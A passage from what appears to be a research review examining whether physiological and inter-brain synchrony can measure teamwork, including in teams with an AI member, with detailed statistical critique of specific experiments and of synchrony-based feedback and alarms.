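It therefore seems better to treat "physiological synchrony" as the name of a type of calculation than of a single thing that happens in teams. Réveillé, Vergotte and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating interbrain synchrony under teamwork disruption*, suggest that autonomic synchrony may reflect shared emotion, behavioural synchrony coordination, and inter-brain synchrony shared thinking. If they are right, we should expect weak correlations between the three kinds, and evidence about one does little to support claims about another. A company selling wristbands could not then rely on a meta-analysis of brain recordings.

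### How reviewers judge the research

Reviewers of the same field have reached noticeably different conclusions. *A Review of Using Wearable Technology to Assess Team Functioning and Performance* (Halgas, Van Eijndhoven and colleagues, 2023) found "considerable support" for links between coordinated signals and how well teams function, though it described the field as nascent. It covered behavioural as well as physiological signals. A review can also correctly report many links when some are positive and others negative, which is of limited help to a supervisor who needs to know whether a rising score is a good sign.

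Reviews of autonomic synchrony have become more cautious. *Interpersonal Autonomic Physiology* (2017) reported that synchrony occurs in both new and established relationships and correlates with several psychological and social measures. Mayo, Lavidor and Gordon published a meta-analysis, *Interpersonal autonomic nervous system synchrony and its association to relationship and performance*, in 2021. Gordon and the physicist Ronny Bartsch conclude in *Correlates of interpersonal physiological synchrony and sources of empirical heterogeneity* (2026) that the psychological meaning of synchrony "remains ambiguous" despite decades of work.

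Gordon and Bartsch group the correlates of synchrony into those related to relationships, performance, and the individual, a variety that makes any single score hard to interpret. Bar-Ilan University's *New review calls for deeper, more dynamic understanding of human physiological connection* adds that many studies report conflicting or null results. Gordon and Bartsch call for replications and for experiments that try to change synchrony, for example by giving people feedback on it. Yang, Wiltshire and colleagues review 30 studies of such feedback in *Biofeedback in Team Settings*, which the later section on oversight discusses.

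Inconsistent methods make the results hard to combine. *Measurement of interpersonal physiological synchrony in dyads* recommends choosing a period of analysis that suits both the speed of the bodily signal and the psychological process of interest. Two studies that use very different periods may both report "synchrony" but could not detect the same events.

*Reviewing digital collaborative interactions with multimodal hyperscanning through an ever-growing database* (Vorreuther, Brouwer and Vukelić, 2026) covers 45 studies in which people collaborated through screens, shared software or virtual environments. Only seven combined different kinds of signal, so the rest could not show whether brain and body signals agree. The typical study recorded two strangers of the same sex with the same role, whereas many working teams are larger, know each other and divide the work. The reviewers warn that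 results from face-to-face work may not apply to digital work, and they call for clearer reporting standards. They have put the studies in a public database, which could make future meta-analyses easier.

Larger teams and some important outcomes have received little attention. *Interpersonal Synchrony Research in Human Groups* describes current understanding of groups with more than two members as limited. When Zhecheva and colleagues looked for physiological or behavioural measures of a team's shared awareness of its situation, their initial search found only one suitable study. A supervisor of the search-and-rescue team would most want to monitor this shared awareness.

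### Preregistered experiments

Réveillé and colleagues preregistered their 2025 experiment, meaning they published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a prediction. In the 30-minute task, 40 pairs copied a route on a map. One person, the guide, could see the route and described it aloud. The other, the drawer, steered a cursor that never stopped moving. A curtain hid each person's screen from the other.

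Real pairs were more synchronised than pseudo-pairs in four of six brain regions, by 0.38 to 0.72 standard deviations. In the other two regions the differences were 0.13 or less and not significant. These effects are much smaller than the 1.98 in the first meta-analysis, although that figure came from comparing cooperation with other conditions, not real pairs with pseudo-pairs. The researchers analysed the narrow frequency range in which average synchrony was highest, which may have favoured the real pairs.

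They had predicted that synchrony would rise as the pairs developed a shared understanding, and that pairs with a steeper rise would draw the route more accurately. Instead, synchrony stayed level on average, and its trend did not predict accuracy. This does not directly contradict the earlier meta-analysis, because a pair's trend in synchrony over time is different from its average level.

The same laboratory's 2026 experiment, also preregistered, is a more direct test of synchrony as a real-time measure. Réveillé and colleagues gave 49 pairs a 20-minute version of the map task, with 202 icons on the maps as landmarks. After ten minutes, four-fifths of the icons suddenly disappeared for a randomly chosen group of pairs, and none of the remaining turns in the route fell on an icon. The other pairs continued as before.

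The disruption changed how the pairs communicated (p = 0.004) and how well they performed (p < 0.001). The researchers found no evidence that it affected the average level of inter-brain synchrony, its trend, or how regularly it fluctuated. They suggest that synchrony may reflect a stable condition of the pair rather than a reaction to events, which would count against using it as a direct marker of teamwork.

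The experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the two groups were about equal in size, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 0.8 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The researchers also mention that a different way of calculating synchrony might have shown a change. Still, this was a favourable test. The experiment found no change in synchrony even though the disruption lasted ten minutes, damaged the pairs' performance and affected their conversation.

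Réveillé and colleagues cite a similar result for autonomic signals. Hałgas and colleagues studied 30 teams that had to redistribute their tasks after an unexpected computer failure, and found no significant change in heart or skin conductance synchrony.

### Which findings have repeated

An exact replication repeats the same task and analysis with new people. Studies of synchrony more often change the task, the kind of participant or the measure, so when a result fails to repeat, it is hard to tell whether the first result was wrong or the change led to a different one.

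Studies of parents and children come closest to a series of replications. St. Clair, Contini and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical pipeline optimisation in developmental fNIRS hyperscanning data*, recorded 47 mothers and their children aged four to six as they solved problems together and separately. They wanted to check whether earlier results would hold up if the data were cleaned better. Blood flow in the scalp also affects fNIRS, so they measured it with extra detectors close to the light source, where the light passes through little besides scalp, and removed that signal from the other recordings.

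Activity in the scalp had inflated the synchrony scores. After correction for this, synchrony was still higher when mothers and children worked together, and higher than in phase-randomised data. This is encouraging for the basic finding, but the inflation suggests that studies without the correction overstate synchrony.

Evidence for the link with performance is less consistent. St. Clair and colleagues report that Nguyen and colleagues found the link in mothers and children in 2020 but not in fathers and children the following year. In St. Clair and colleagues' own data, pairs with higher synchrony in oxygenated blood did better, but the results for deoxygenated blood were inconsistent. The two signals should agree if they reflect the same brain activity.

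Among autonomic signals, heart synchrony has been linked to cohesion more than once. Tomashin, Gordon and Wallot (2022), in *Interpersonal Physiological Synchrony Predicts Group Cohesion*, re-analysed data on 261 people from two laboratory studies with different group tasks. A re-analysis can show that a result does not depend on one calculation, but it does not test new people. In *Interpersonal physiological synchrony in piano ensemble performance*, experts rated duos with higher heart rate synchrony as more cohesive. However, the experts judged how well the musicians played together, whereas the earlier studies asked members how united they felt.

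| Finding | Later tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Parents and children synchronise more when solving problems together than alone | Nguyen and colleagues in 2021 and 2024; St. Clair and colleagues | Repeated |
| More synchronised parents and children perform better | Nguyen and colleagues in 2021, with fathers; Reindl and colleagues, with older girls; St. Clair and colleagues | Not found in the first two; mixed in the third |
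| Eye contact strengthens the coupling between infants' and parents' EEG | Haresign and colleagues in 2023 | Not repeated |
| Inter-brain synchrony appears while pairs copy a route | Réveillé and colleagues in 2026 | Repeated by the same laboratory |
| Heart synchrony accompanies group cohesion | Tomashin and colleagues; the piano study | Repeated, but with different meanings of cohesion |

Comparisons between interacting and not interacting replicate most consistently. Results about how well people interact, which are the ones a supervisor needs, are less consistent.

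### Why positive averages and doubts about validity are compatible

In the disrupted map task, pairs reliably showed synchrony while working together, but their synchrony did not change when their teamwork did. Researchers could correctly include this experiment in a meta-analysis as evidence that cooperation and synchrony go together, and critics could also correctly cite it as evidence that synchrony is a poor measure of teamwork.

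Pooling also preserves any bias that the studies share. Suppose that attending to the same objects raises synchrony by 0.4 standard deviations in every cooperative task, and that mutual adjustment adds only 0.1. A meta-analysis of 13 studies would give an average of about 0.5. Adding more studies would narrow the confidence interval without revealing that most of the effect came from shared attention. Using many different tasks, as the studies in the first meta-analysis did, helps to rule out causes specific to one task, but not causes that most cooperative tasks share.

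An average can also be positive when the relationship is negative in many settings. If the correlation between synchrony and performance averaged 0.2 across workplaces, with a standard deviation of 0.3, it would be negative in about a quarter of them. A large enough meta-analysis would find a significant positive effect, but a supervisor in a workplace with a negative correlation would be wrong to treat high synchrony as a good sign. Gordon, Tomashin and Mayo argue in *A Theory of Flexible Multimodal Synchrony* that acting as one is not always best, because many situations also require people to act independently. In *Interpersonal Physiological Synchrony During Dyadic Joint Action Is Increased by Task Novelty*, heart rate synchrony rose when pairs switched to a new version of the task, but their ratings of the interaction fell.

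Finally, a correlation across teams may not hold within a team over time. Teams whose members get on well might have higher synchrony throughout and also perform better, which would produce a positive correlation across teams even if each team's synchrony stayed the same when its work began to go wrong. For live monitoring, researchers would need to pool correlations between synchrony and performance within each team over time. That requires many recordings of the same team, and the volleyball study, one of the few to attempt this, had only nine practices.

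## Experiments with teams that include an AI or a robot

A supervisor of a human-AI team needs to know whether results from human teams still hold when one member is an AI. Experiments that seem to test this often test something else. Some measure synchrony between people who share an AI teammate. Others examine what happens to synchrony when a person's only partner is an AI. Still others record how one person's brain or body reacts to an AI, which requires no second person and does not measure synchrony.

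In several of these experiments, the "AI" was a hidden person or a script. This lets researchers change what people believe about a teammate while keeping its behaviour roughly the same. But these experiments measure how people respond to the idea of an AI, which may differ from how they respond to a real system's mistakes, delays or style of communication.

### Replacing a person with a supposed AI

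In the virtual spacecraft experiment by Qin and colleagues, one pilot steered left and right, another steered up and down, and a third controlled the speed. Each pilot saw a different part of the view. The team had to fly through 15 rings, which became smaller after every five, and the flight ended as soon as they hit or missed one. Each team made up to 135 flights over three sessions. In some flights the pilots could not communicate, in some they could use only command words such as "up" or "faster", and in the rest they could talk freely.

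In 10 teams, all three pilots were new to the task. In the other 12, an expert experimenter using a voice changer played the speed pilot, Alice, the supposed AI.

Teams with Alice passed through fewer rings than all-human teams (p = 0.0001), even though Alice knew the task better than any participant. Their two human members also pressed their controls more often and spoke less. Less talking cannot explain the whole gap in rings, because the gap was about as significant in flights where nobody could communicate (p = 0.0016) as in flights with free speech (p = 0.0013). Trust in Alice rose with each session, even though the all-human teams' lead was statistically significant in the second and third sessions but not in the first. A supervisor who relied on trust ratings could have concluded that the teams with Alice were catching up.

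The researchers measured EEG synchrony between the two steering pilots in both kinds of team, so each team supplied one comparable pair.

| Frequency band | Higher synchrony in | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | Teams with Alice | 0.19 |
| Theta | Teams with Alice | 0.026 |
| Alpha | All-human teams | Not significant |
| Beta | All-human teams | Not significant |

Correcting for the four bands would raise the theta p-value to about 0.11. In their discussion, Qin and colleagues say that including Alice reduced alpha and beta synchrony, although the difference was not significant, and they connect this with the worse performance. *Teaming with AI*, Qin and Sajda's two-page summary of the project, repeats the difference without mentioning that it was not significant. Someone who read only the summary would probably think the experiment had shown that an AI teammate weakens alpha and beta synchrony.

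The researchers also compared the two kinds of team within each difficulty level, session and communication rule, which added 36 tests. After correction for all 36, only the higher theta synchrony with Alice when the pilots could talk freely would remain significant (p = 0.0004).

Qin and colleagues suggest that the higher theta synchrony reflects extra effort to make up for the AI's limitations, which resembles the effort explanation for the Tetris result. But they interpret higher alpha and beta synchrony in the all-human teams as a sign of smooth collaboration. If high synchrony can indicate extra effort in one band and smooth collaboration in another, a supervisor would need to know in advance which band to watch and what a rise in it means.

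The theta difference could also have come from the simulator. The researchers made steering harder by adding turbulence at 5 Hz, which is inside the theta band. Both pilots saw the same spacecraft shake, so their brains could have followed the same rhythm without any influence between them. The researchers also calculated synchrony from four-second windows around each ring, when both pilots were reacting to the same event. If the pilots flying with Alice were more aroused, as their pupils suggested, they may have responded more strongly to what they both saw. The article reports no comparison with pseudo-pairs. Pairing pilots from different teams at the same ring would show how much synchrony came from the shared events, but it would capture the turbulence's effect only if the shaking was identical in every flight.

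### Why the comparison does not isolate the AI

The two kinds of spacecraft team differed in when they were tested, as well as in what participants believed about the third pilot. Qin and colleagues ran all the human teams in a first phase and the teams with Alice in a second, so any change in recruitment, equipment or the experimenters' experience would affect one kind of team more than the other.

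They also excluded a much larger share of the all-human teams. Of 23 teams with three participants, they excluded five because someone did not finish all the sessions and eight because of technical problems. They excluded only one of the 13 teams with Alice. If less committed teams dropped out of the first phase, the remaining human teams would be unusually good.

Another difference is that Alice already flew well. This should have helped the team, which makes the poor performance more surprising. But beginners may find it easier to coordinate with another beginner who is learning at the same pace than with a skilled partner. The experimenter also used a monitor and keyboard, while the participants used headsets and handheld controllers.

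In a better comparison, the same expert would fly with one set of teams, and the researchers would tell a random half of those teams that the expert was an AI. To separate the effects of label and behaviour, a second set of teams would fly with a real AI, and a random half of them would believe it was a person.

The search-and-rescue experiment by Spenceley and Mehta avoids some of these problems because every pair worked with both the human and the robot navigator, so fixed differences between teams could not explain the result. Synchrony was higher with the robot in six comparisons of electrode sites and frequency bands, but the differences were very small. At the site with the clearest result, the average score over all frequencies, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.373 with the human and 0.382 with the robot.

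If the researchers tested all 32 electrodes in four bands and in the combined signal, they made 160 comparisons, of which about eight would be significant by chance. All six differences point the same way, which favours a real effect, although they are not independent of one another. The article's methods section also swaps the usual definitions of alpha and beta, so it is unclear which band changed at some sites.

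The participants also knew the human navigator better than the robot. Before the searches, the researcher who posed as a participant spent five to ten minutes with the pair getting acquainted and planning a picnic. The robot did not take part. This may partly explain why the commanders trusted the robot less.

The link between higher synchrony and fewer victims found is also less certain than the reported p-value of 0.006 suggests. That value fits a regression with about 42 observations, but there were only 21 or 22 teams (the article gives both numbers), so the analysis seems to have counted each team twice, once with each navigator. Teams had slightly higher synchrony with the robot and found slightly fewer victims (4.2 compared with 4.7, not a significant difference), so the change of navigator could explain part of the link. The researchers could check this by testing the link separately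 for each navigator.

### Whether synchrony tracks teamwork when an AI is present

Synchrony could still show which teams are working well even if an AI teammate changes its average level. Micek and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment from Lucca Eloy and Leanne Hirshfield's research group in which two people and an artificial agent allocated resources. Pairs whose fNIRS signals returned to the same state more often (a higher recurrence rate) showed less coordination, strategy formulation and management of emotions. The suggested explanation is that these teams were stuck, while teams with less regular signals were adapting.

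This may be a warning sign, but recurrence differs from synchrony. A pair that coordinates more may also talk and move more, and movement makes the signals less regular. The correlation could then be real, but a supervisor could learn just as much from a microphone as from the recurrence rate.

Micek and colleagues found a similar negative correlation in their escape-room teams, and consider it a replication. Teams with a higher recurrence rate used fewer words related to conflict, motivation and emotion (−0.72), and teams that used more of these words produced worse designs. The researchers suggest that the less regular, more adaptive teams may have spent less time resolving conflicts, but the negative correlation means that the less regular teams used more of these words. The correlation was negative in both experiments, but higher recurrence seems to have accompanied worse teamwork in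 the first and possibly better teamwork in the second.

The escape-room experiment is one of the few with a real AI system. All 12 teams could ask ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for help with their designs, so there was no comparison group without it. The researchers also did not analyse how much each team used it or what for. The results can therefore show whether synchrony was related to performance in teams with access to ChatGPT, but not how ChatGPT affected synchrony.

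The answer depended heavily on how the researchers calculated synchrony. The table lists the correlations they reported between their synchrony indices and the quality of the escape rooms, with 95% intervals calculated here from the number of teams.

| Index | Teams | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-empath, third nonlinear version | 10 | 0.59 | −0.06 to 0.89 |
| Driver-empath, first nonlinear version | 10 | 0.55 | −0.12 to 0.88 |
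| Mutual information | 12 | 0.23 | −0.40 to 0.71 |
| Delta coherence | 12 | −0.36 | −0.77 to 0.27 |
| Theta coherence | 12 | −0.36 | −0.77 to 0.27 |
| Driver-empath, second nonlinear version | 10 | −0.50 | −0.86 to 0.19 |

Every interval includes zero, so none of these correlations is significant at the 5% level. The researchers also calculated ten team-level indices and discuss the stronger results. If all ten were unrelated to design quality and to each other, at least one would still show a correlation with design quality of 0.59 or stronger, positive or negative, about 40% of the time.

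Extreme values may explain why versions of the same model disagree. An hour of recording gives about 239 overlapping windows, so the one window that scored −442 in the first nonlinear version would lower its team's mean by about 1.8, which is twice the typical score. Just 30 seconds of bad data in one window could change a team's ranking. Using each team's median instead of its mean would reduce the problem.

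Micek and colleagues also fitted decision trees, which divide teams into groups according to their scores. The tree for the third nonlinear version accounted for 52% of the variation in design quality. The researchers required at least five teams in each final group, so with ten teams the tree could only separate the five highest scores from the five lowest. The 52% measures how well that single split fits these ten teams, and the same cut-off might not work for other teams.

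Correlations with what the teams said have similar problems. The researchers used a dictionary to count words about planning, carrying out the task, interpersonal matters and general teamwork. Ten indices and four categories give 40 correlations, of which about two would be significant by chance. The researchers also left out the most and least talkative teams, which strengthened several correlations. The strongest was −0.83, between one driver-empath index and interpersonal words, but even this would not be significant after correction for 40 tests.

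The direction of the relationship also depended on whether the researchers compared teams or moments. Teams with a higher average recurrence rate used slightly fewer planning words (−0.24), but in a model of individual 30-second windows that included other measures, higher recurrence went with more planning words. A supervisor watching one team would need the comparison of moments and could be misled by the comparison of teams.

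Across all 12 teams in the published tables, a simpler measure, the total number of teamwork-related words, correlates with design quality as strongly as the best EEG index does (about −0.60). The team that used the fewest of these words had the second-best design, and the team that used the most had the second-worst. Without these two teams, the correlation shrinks to about −0.17. Word counts are therefore not a proven measure either, but researchers can obtain them without electrodes, and a useful synchrony index would have to provide information that word counts don't.

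An exploratory study of this size can help researchers decide which index to test next. They would need about 85 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and they would have to choose the index beforehand.

### Comparing AI advice with other feedback

In *Cognitive anchoring by large language models accelerates group consensus*, Yang and Jiang compared teams that had a real AI with teams that did not. They used fNIRS to record 32 three-person teams while each team designed a cruise ship cabin. In each team, one person was responsible for structure and safety, one for appearance, and one for energy and the environment. The three had to agree on 15 features, such as window size and fire protection, and a fixed formula scored each design.

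Each of the four conditions had eight teams. Teams in the first received no feedback, and those in the second saw their score after each attempt. Teams in the third also received explanations and advice generated from fixed rules. Those in the fourth could consult the language model Qwen3-Max for two minutes before submitting each design, but the people made the decision.

As their title states, Yang and Jiang conclude that the model helped teams agree sooner. However, the model's instructions included the hidden penalties for bad combinations of features, which teams without feedback never saw. Better information could therefore explain an effect on consensus, regardless of who provided it. The teams given rule-based advice are the most useful comparison because they also learned about the penalties, but only after submitting a design. With eight teams in each group, a comparison of two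 conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.5 standard deviations.

The synchrony scores need a further check because Yang and Jiang averaged correlations between brain regions in different people, ignoring whether each was positive or negative, so even unrelated signals score above zero, and score higher in shorter recordings. For signals filtered like theirs, chance alone would give an average of roughly 0.08 over ten minutes and 0.12 over four minutes.

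Consulting the AI split each AI team's discussion into two shorter parts, which the researchers scored separately and averaged, whereas the other teams had one longer period to score. The AI teams could therefore have appeared more synchronised just because the consultation left shorter periods to score. Subtracting the scores of surrogate data of the same lengths would correct for this. During the consultation, everyone in the team would also be reading the same answers, which could raise synchrony even if they disagreed about what to do.

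### When the only partner is an AI

Inter-brain synchrony is measured between people, so a study of one person working with an AI can report it only by pairing that person with someone else.

*Agency Perception and Brain Synchrony* (2024) uses fNIRS to compare human and AI opponents. Pairs of people who played each other had higher synchrony than pseudo-pairs, but there was no measurable synchrony when people played against the AI. If the two people in each AI comparison were not also playing with each other, we would expect this, because they were not interacting. The same would be true of two people who each played a separate human opponent. The result does not show that an AI prevents people from coordinating, and it concerns opponents, whose relationship may differ from that of teammates.

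Researchers could instead compare a person's signals with what the AI does, for example by testing whether someone's pupils dilate each time the AI gives an instruction. This would measure the person's reaction to the AI, not physiological synchrony.

Qin and Sajda describe a method that might work for a team that includes an AI. They trained a model to predict one person's next control action from the other members' earlier actions and bodily signals. Teams whose actions were easier to predict performed better. The method doesn't need bodily signals from the person whose actions it predicts, so researchers could in principle put an AI in that position. But Qin and Sajda developed it with all-human teams, and an AI might be easy to predict because it repeats the same mistake, in which case easy prediction would not be a sign of good teamwork.

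### How individuals react to an AI

Individual reactions are easier to study because they do not require two people. In the spacecraft experiment, participants flying with Alice had larger pupils and blinked more often. Qin and colleagues take the larger pupils as a sign of higher arousal, and the blinking as a sign of either lower engagement or greater mental load. The cause of the blinking matters because a supervisor might give an overloaded pilot less to do but a disengaged pilot more responsibility.

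Several brain regions that help people infer others' intentions also seem to respond differently to people and machines. In *Agency Perception and Brain Synchrony*, the medial prefrontal cortex was more active when people faced a human opponent. The difference was clearest in activity that rose and fell in cycles of about 50 to 100 seconds, so a live measure based on it would take minutes to respond.

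In the search exercise, Spenceley and Mehta found that mission commanders had less theta activity near the right temporoparietal junction when the navigator was a robot (p = 0.01). This was the only significant result among eight comparisons (two roles at four electrode sites), and it would not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Safety officers showed no significant change, perhaps because they dealt mainly with the commander.

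Eloy and colleagues' 2022 experiment is more informative about why people trust an agent, because they varied how reliable the agent was and whether it explained its choices and gave its level of certainty. Nineteen pairs used historical crime data from Denver to decide where to place police and surveillance resources. Each person could see different kinds of crime, so they had to share information. The agent, a pre-programmed "AI", placed 12 of the 24 resources in each six-minute round, and either person could move them.

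People trusted the agent less when it was unreliable or gave no explanations. Without explanations, they also trusted their human partner slightly less and rated their teamwork lower. How an agent communicates can therefore affect how people see each other, which is one reason to measure the whole team. However, neither unreliability nor a lack of explanations significantly affected how many of the agent's placements people accepted. A supervisor checking whether people relied on the agent too much would learn more from counting rejected placements than from trust ratings.

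The brain results were weaker than the survey results. The researchers recorded 42 channels per person, so about two would differ by chance at the 5% level in each comparison. When they compared reliable and unreliable agents, oxygenated blood differed in one channel and deoxygenated blood in none. When they removed the explanations, oxygenated blood differed in four channels and deoxygenated blood in five, but only one channel showed both differences.

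Eloy and colleagues also examined the 15 seconds before a person moved one of the agent's resources. In some conditions, part of the prefrontal cortex was more active before these rejections than during similar periods when the person left the resource in place. They conclude that predicting trust from fNIRS is feasible, but their results do not yet show how accurate it would be, because they averaged many decisions for each person and did not report how often the signal predicted a single decision correctly. A person about to move a resource is also choosing a new place for it and preparing to use the mouse, so the activity might reflect planning rather than distrust. Researchers could separate the two by asking people to press a button for both acceptance and rejection.

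*Enhancing Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming Systems with Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) continues the same group's work on systems that respond to such signals. If individual signals prove reliable, they would have a practical advantage over synchrony, because a supervisor could use them even when only one person works with the AI.

### How far results from human teams carry over

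The experiments differ in what played the AI and in whose signals the researchers analysed.

| Experiment | What played the AI | Signals analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Expert experimenter | Individual reactions and synchrony between two people |
| Spenceley and Mehta | Hidden experimenter using recorded lines | Individual reactions and synchrony between two people |
| Eloy and colleagues (2022) | Pre-programmed agent | Individual reactions |
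| *Agency Perception and Brain Synchrony* | AI opponent | Individual reactions and synchrony between people |
| Micek and colleagues | GPT-4o | Individual reactions and synchrony among three or four people |
| Yang and Jiang | Qwen3-Max | Individual reactions and synchrony among three people |

Only two of these experiments used an identified, working language model. One used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and the other used a September 2025 version of Qwen3-Max. Neither model was current by late 2026. Both answered questions in a chat window, and people decided what to do with the answers. An AI that does part of the work itself could leave its teammates with fewer shared events and less reason to talk, and both changes could affect synchrony.

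The methods used to study all-human teams, and the known errors in those methods, are the parts of that research most likely to apply to teams that include an AI. This is because shared events can make two people look synchronised whether their third teammate is a person or an AI.

There is much less reason to assume that the link between synchrony and performance carries over to human-AI teams. Qin and colleagues report that higher alpha and beta synchrony accompanied better performance in their all-human teams, but this doesn't show that the same link exists in the teams with Alice. The result also comes from only ten teams, and with that few, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.4 in human teams and zero in human-AI teams, researchers would need about 90 teams of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

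Micek and colleagues searched for open EEG datasets of three or more people working together and found four. The largest search-and-rescue dataset, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, covers 40 three-person teams and includes brain, heart, skin, eye and voice recordings. They list no AI teammate for any of the four. Researchers could use these recordings to discard synchrony indices that give erratic results and choose one, but they would still need to test it in new teams with a real AI.

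Until someone has done this, a supervisor should not apply a threshold from human teams to a human-AI team. Even a threshold calibrated with one AI system might need rechecking after an update, because a new version that speaks more often or does more of the task could change the team's synchrony without changing how well the team works together.

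## Using synchrony for oversight: feedback trials, error rates and simpler signals

Some uses of a synchrony score require more accuracy than others. An instructor who replays part of a recording because of a meaningless peak loses a minute, but a supervisor who stops a search for the same reason delays help to the victims.

The least consequential use of a synchrony score is review after a task. The instructor uses the score only to choose which minutes to replay, and can check the video before concluding anything. Feedback during the task usually gives the team a picture or sound that changes with the score. Members can ignore it, though it may distract them. An adaptive AI would use the score to change its own behaviour, for example by explaining more or handing a task back to a person. An alarm would alert a supervisor that a team may be failing and that someone should step in.

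The order of the last two is debatable. A supervisor can check an alarm before acting, while an AI that adapts by itself may act on a wrong score before anyone notices. The AI's changes could also affect the synchrony it is measuring. For example, if it treats falling synchrony as a sign of overload and sends fewer messages, the team has fewer events in common. That may lower synchrony further and lead the AI to send even fewer messages.

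### Trials of feedback to teams

Yang and colleagues reviewed 30 studies that gave teams feedback on their members' bodily signals. They conclude that feedback can even out how much each person talks, make members more aware of how the team is working, and increase feelings of connection and empathy. It also improved performance in pairs. For larger teams, the only evidence of better performance is subjective ratings.

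These conclusions cover team biofeedback in general, which includes showing people each other's heart rates as well as their synchrony. The review's abstract gives no count of the studies that fed back synchrony. It lists insufficient methods for processing team-level data as a research gap, which suggests that many studies displayed each member's signals separately. Autonomic signals are another gap, so the review offers little support for a system based on wristbands.

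Two recent trials gave participants feedback on their synchrony and compared it with sham feedback. In *Promoting Social Connectedness Through Interbrain Neurofeedback*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 57 pairs of students, all strangers, two drawings of brains on a screen. They told every pair that the drawings would move closer together as their brain activity became more similar, and asked them to push the drawings together with their minds for six rounds of 100 seconds. For 28 pairs, the drawings moved according to the coherence of the pair's EEG signals over the last three seconds. The other 29 pairs received sham feedback, with movement generated from random numbers.

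Pairs with real feedback had higher inter-brain synchrony than pairs with sham feedback, and pairs whose synchrony increased more also felt closer and liked and trusted each other more. But the real-time synchrony calculation did not remove blinks or muscle activity, and the students could communicate without words. A pair could therefore have moved the drawings by tensing their faces or nodding together. The researchers' statistical model links feeling connected to a sense of joint control over the drawings. Succeeding at a game together might make strangers like each other regardless of what the game measures.

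In *Shaping inter-brain plasticity*, Francis, Markus and colleagues (2026) ran the animated-fish experiment that Markus and Shamay-Tsoory had proposed. They recorded 44 pairs with fNIRS in three sessions within a week, and the fish responded to synchrony in the inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in imitation and empathy. Their sham was stricter, because it replayed another pair's feedback, and they did not allow speech or body language.

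Real and sham feedback gave similar results in the first two sessions and differed only in the third (p = 0.008), although the researchers had expected synchrony to rise gradually. A further test suggested that this late rise was unlikely to be chance, but the researchers chose the test after seeing the pattern. Synchrony at rest did not change significantly between the start of the first session and the end of the last, so the results don't yet show a lasting effect.

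Feelings of connection grew in both groups, but about two and a half times as steeply in the group that received real feedback. The difference came from questions such as whether people wanted to know their partner better. The groups did not differ significantly on the most direct question, which asked how connected people felt to their partner (p = 0.55).

Markus and Shamay-Tsoory had written that it was unclear how far such training changes behaviour. Neither trial settles this, because both used questionnaires to measure feelings and did not measure how well the pairs did a job together.

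Feedback is harder to provide when people move around. In *NeuResonance*, Dinh, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) built a system that shows a pair's EEG synchrony as a ring of light on their bodies, a changing note in a chord, or a vibration at the wrist. Cameras track both people's heads, and if either moves faster than 200 millimetres a second, the system discards that stretch of EEG and repeats the previous score. People walk at about seven times that speed, so the display would freeze whenever a rescuer crossed a room.

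The feedback can also raise the score directly. Dinh and colleagues chose light, sound and vibration partly because rhythmic stimulation can pull brain rhythms towards its own rhythm. When two people see the same pulsing ring, their brains may respond to it in the same way. Replaying another pair's feedback, as Francis and colleagues did, controls for this reasonably well.

### Army studies of trust in autonomous systems

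US Army researchers have looked for bodily signs of trust because they want systems that can intervene when a crew trusts an autonomous vehicle too much or too little. In a 2020 study by Kristin Schaefer and colleagues, *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, 28 cadets operated a simulated robotic vehicle in pairs on a gunnery range. One drove it and the other controlled its weapon, while a retired master gunner played the commander. The researchers recorded faces, speech, skin conductance and heart rate, and concluded that performance scores and questionnaires do not fully measure trust.

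They also found that the wristbands' software had calculated heart rate incorrectly, so they recalculated it from the raw signal. A supervisor who used the wristband's built-in reading would probably not have noticed the error.

Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle Simulator*, searched about 300 physiological and behavioural measures for signs of trust. Six soldiers spent two weeks in a simulator operating one crewed vehicle and two robotic ones, and a seventh joined as commander for the second week. Automated aids detected targets, displayed the crew's status or took spoken commands. The soldiers repeatedly rated their trust in each other and in the autonomous systems.

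Heart rate variability was higher when soldiers trusted their teammates more (correlation 0.22) and lower when they trusted the autonomous systems more (−0.30). If both results hold up, falling variability in a mixed team could mean more trust in the autonomous system or less trust in a teammate. An adaptive AI would need to distinguish between these before responding.

Average heart rate was less consistently related to trust. It rose with trust on one questionnaire about the autonomous systems (a correlation of 0.37) but not on the other (−0.02). Crowell and colleagues report a correlation of 0.04 with trust in teammates (p = 0.70), although they write that heart rate fell as that trust rose.

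EEG and gaze showed stronger relationships. Greater wariness of the systems went with weaker alpha waves at the back of the head (about −0.70) and with a different vertical gaze position (−0.57). Pupil size varied more when trust in the systems was higher (0.60). These results remained significant after correction for thousands of tests, but the correction does not make up for having only seven people. If one soldier always distrusts machines and happens to have weak alpha waves, that soldier's answers after 17 sessions are not 17 independent pieces of evidence. One statistical model separated high from low wariness perfectly, which the researchers think was probably overfitting.

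A lighter workload may also explain some of the bodily changes that accompanied trust. The aids gave the soldiers less to do, and the crew had more aids in some sessions than in others.

In the same analysis, none of the 287 physiological measures was related to trust in teammates after correction. Crowell and colleagues suggest that trust between people may be detectable only by comparing their signals. In a separate test of synchrony in pupil size, they smoothed each recording over about 85 seconds and correlated every pair. The average correlation was 0.25 for the two soldiers operating the same vehicle and 0.14 for soldiers in different vehicles. Pupils also respond to light, so part of this difference could come from soldiers in the same vehicle looking at similar scenes.

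Across 16 missions, pupil synchrony was not significantly correlated with how cohesive the soldiers felt (0.38, p = 0.14). When the researchers treated each pair in each mission as a separate observation, they had 203 observations and found a significant correlation of 0.23. But seven people form only 21 pairs, so the observations were far from independent. Even if the link is real, it is with how the soldiers felt about each other, not with whether they trusted the autonomous systems appropriately.

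Trust ratings were also unrelated to how quickly the crews hit targets after the targets came into view, with correlations between −0.02 and −0.09. In this simulator, a supervisor could not have used trust to identify which crews were slow to respond, even with a perfect measure of it.

### How often an alarm would be right

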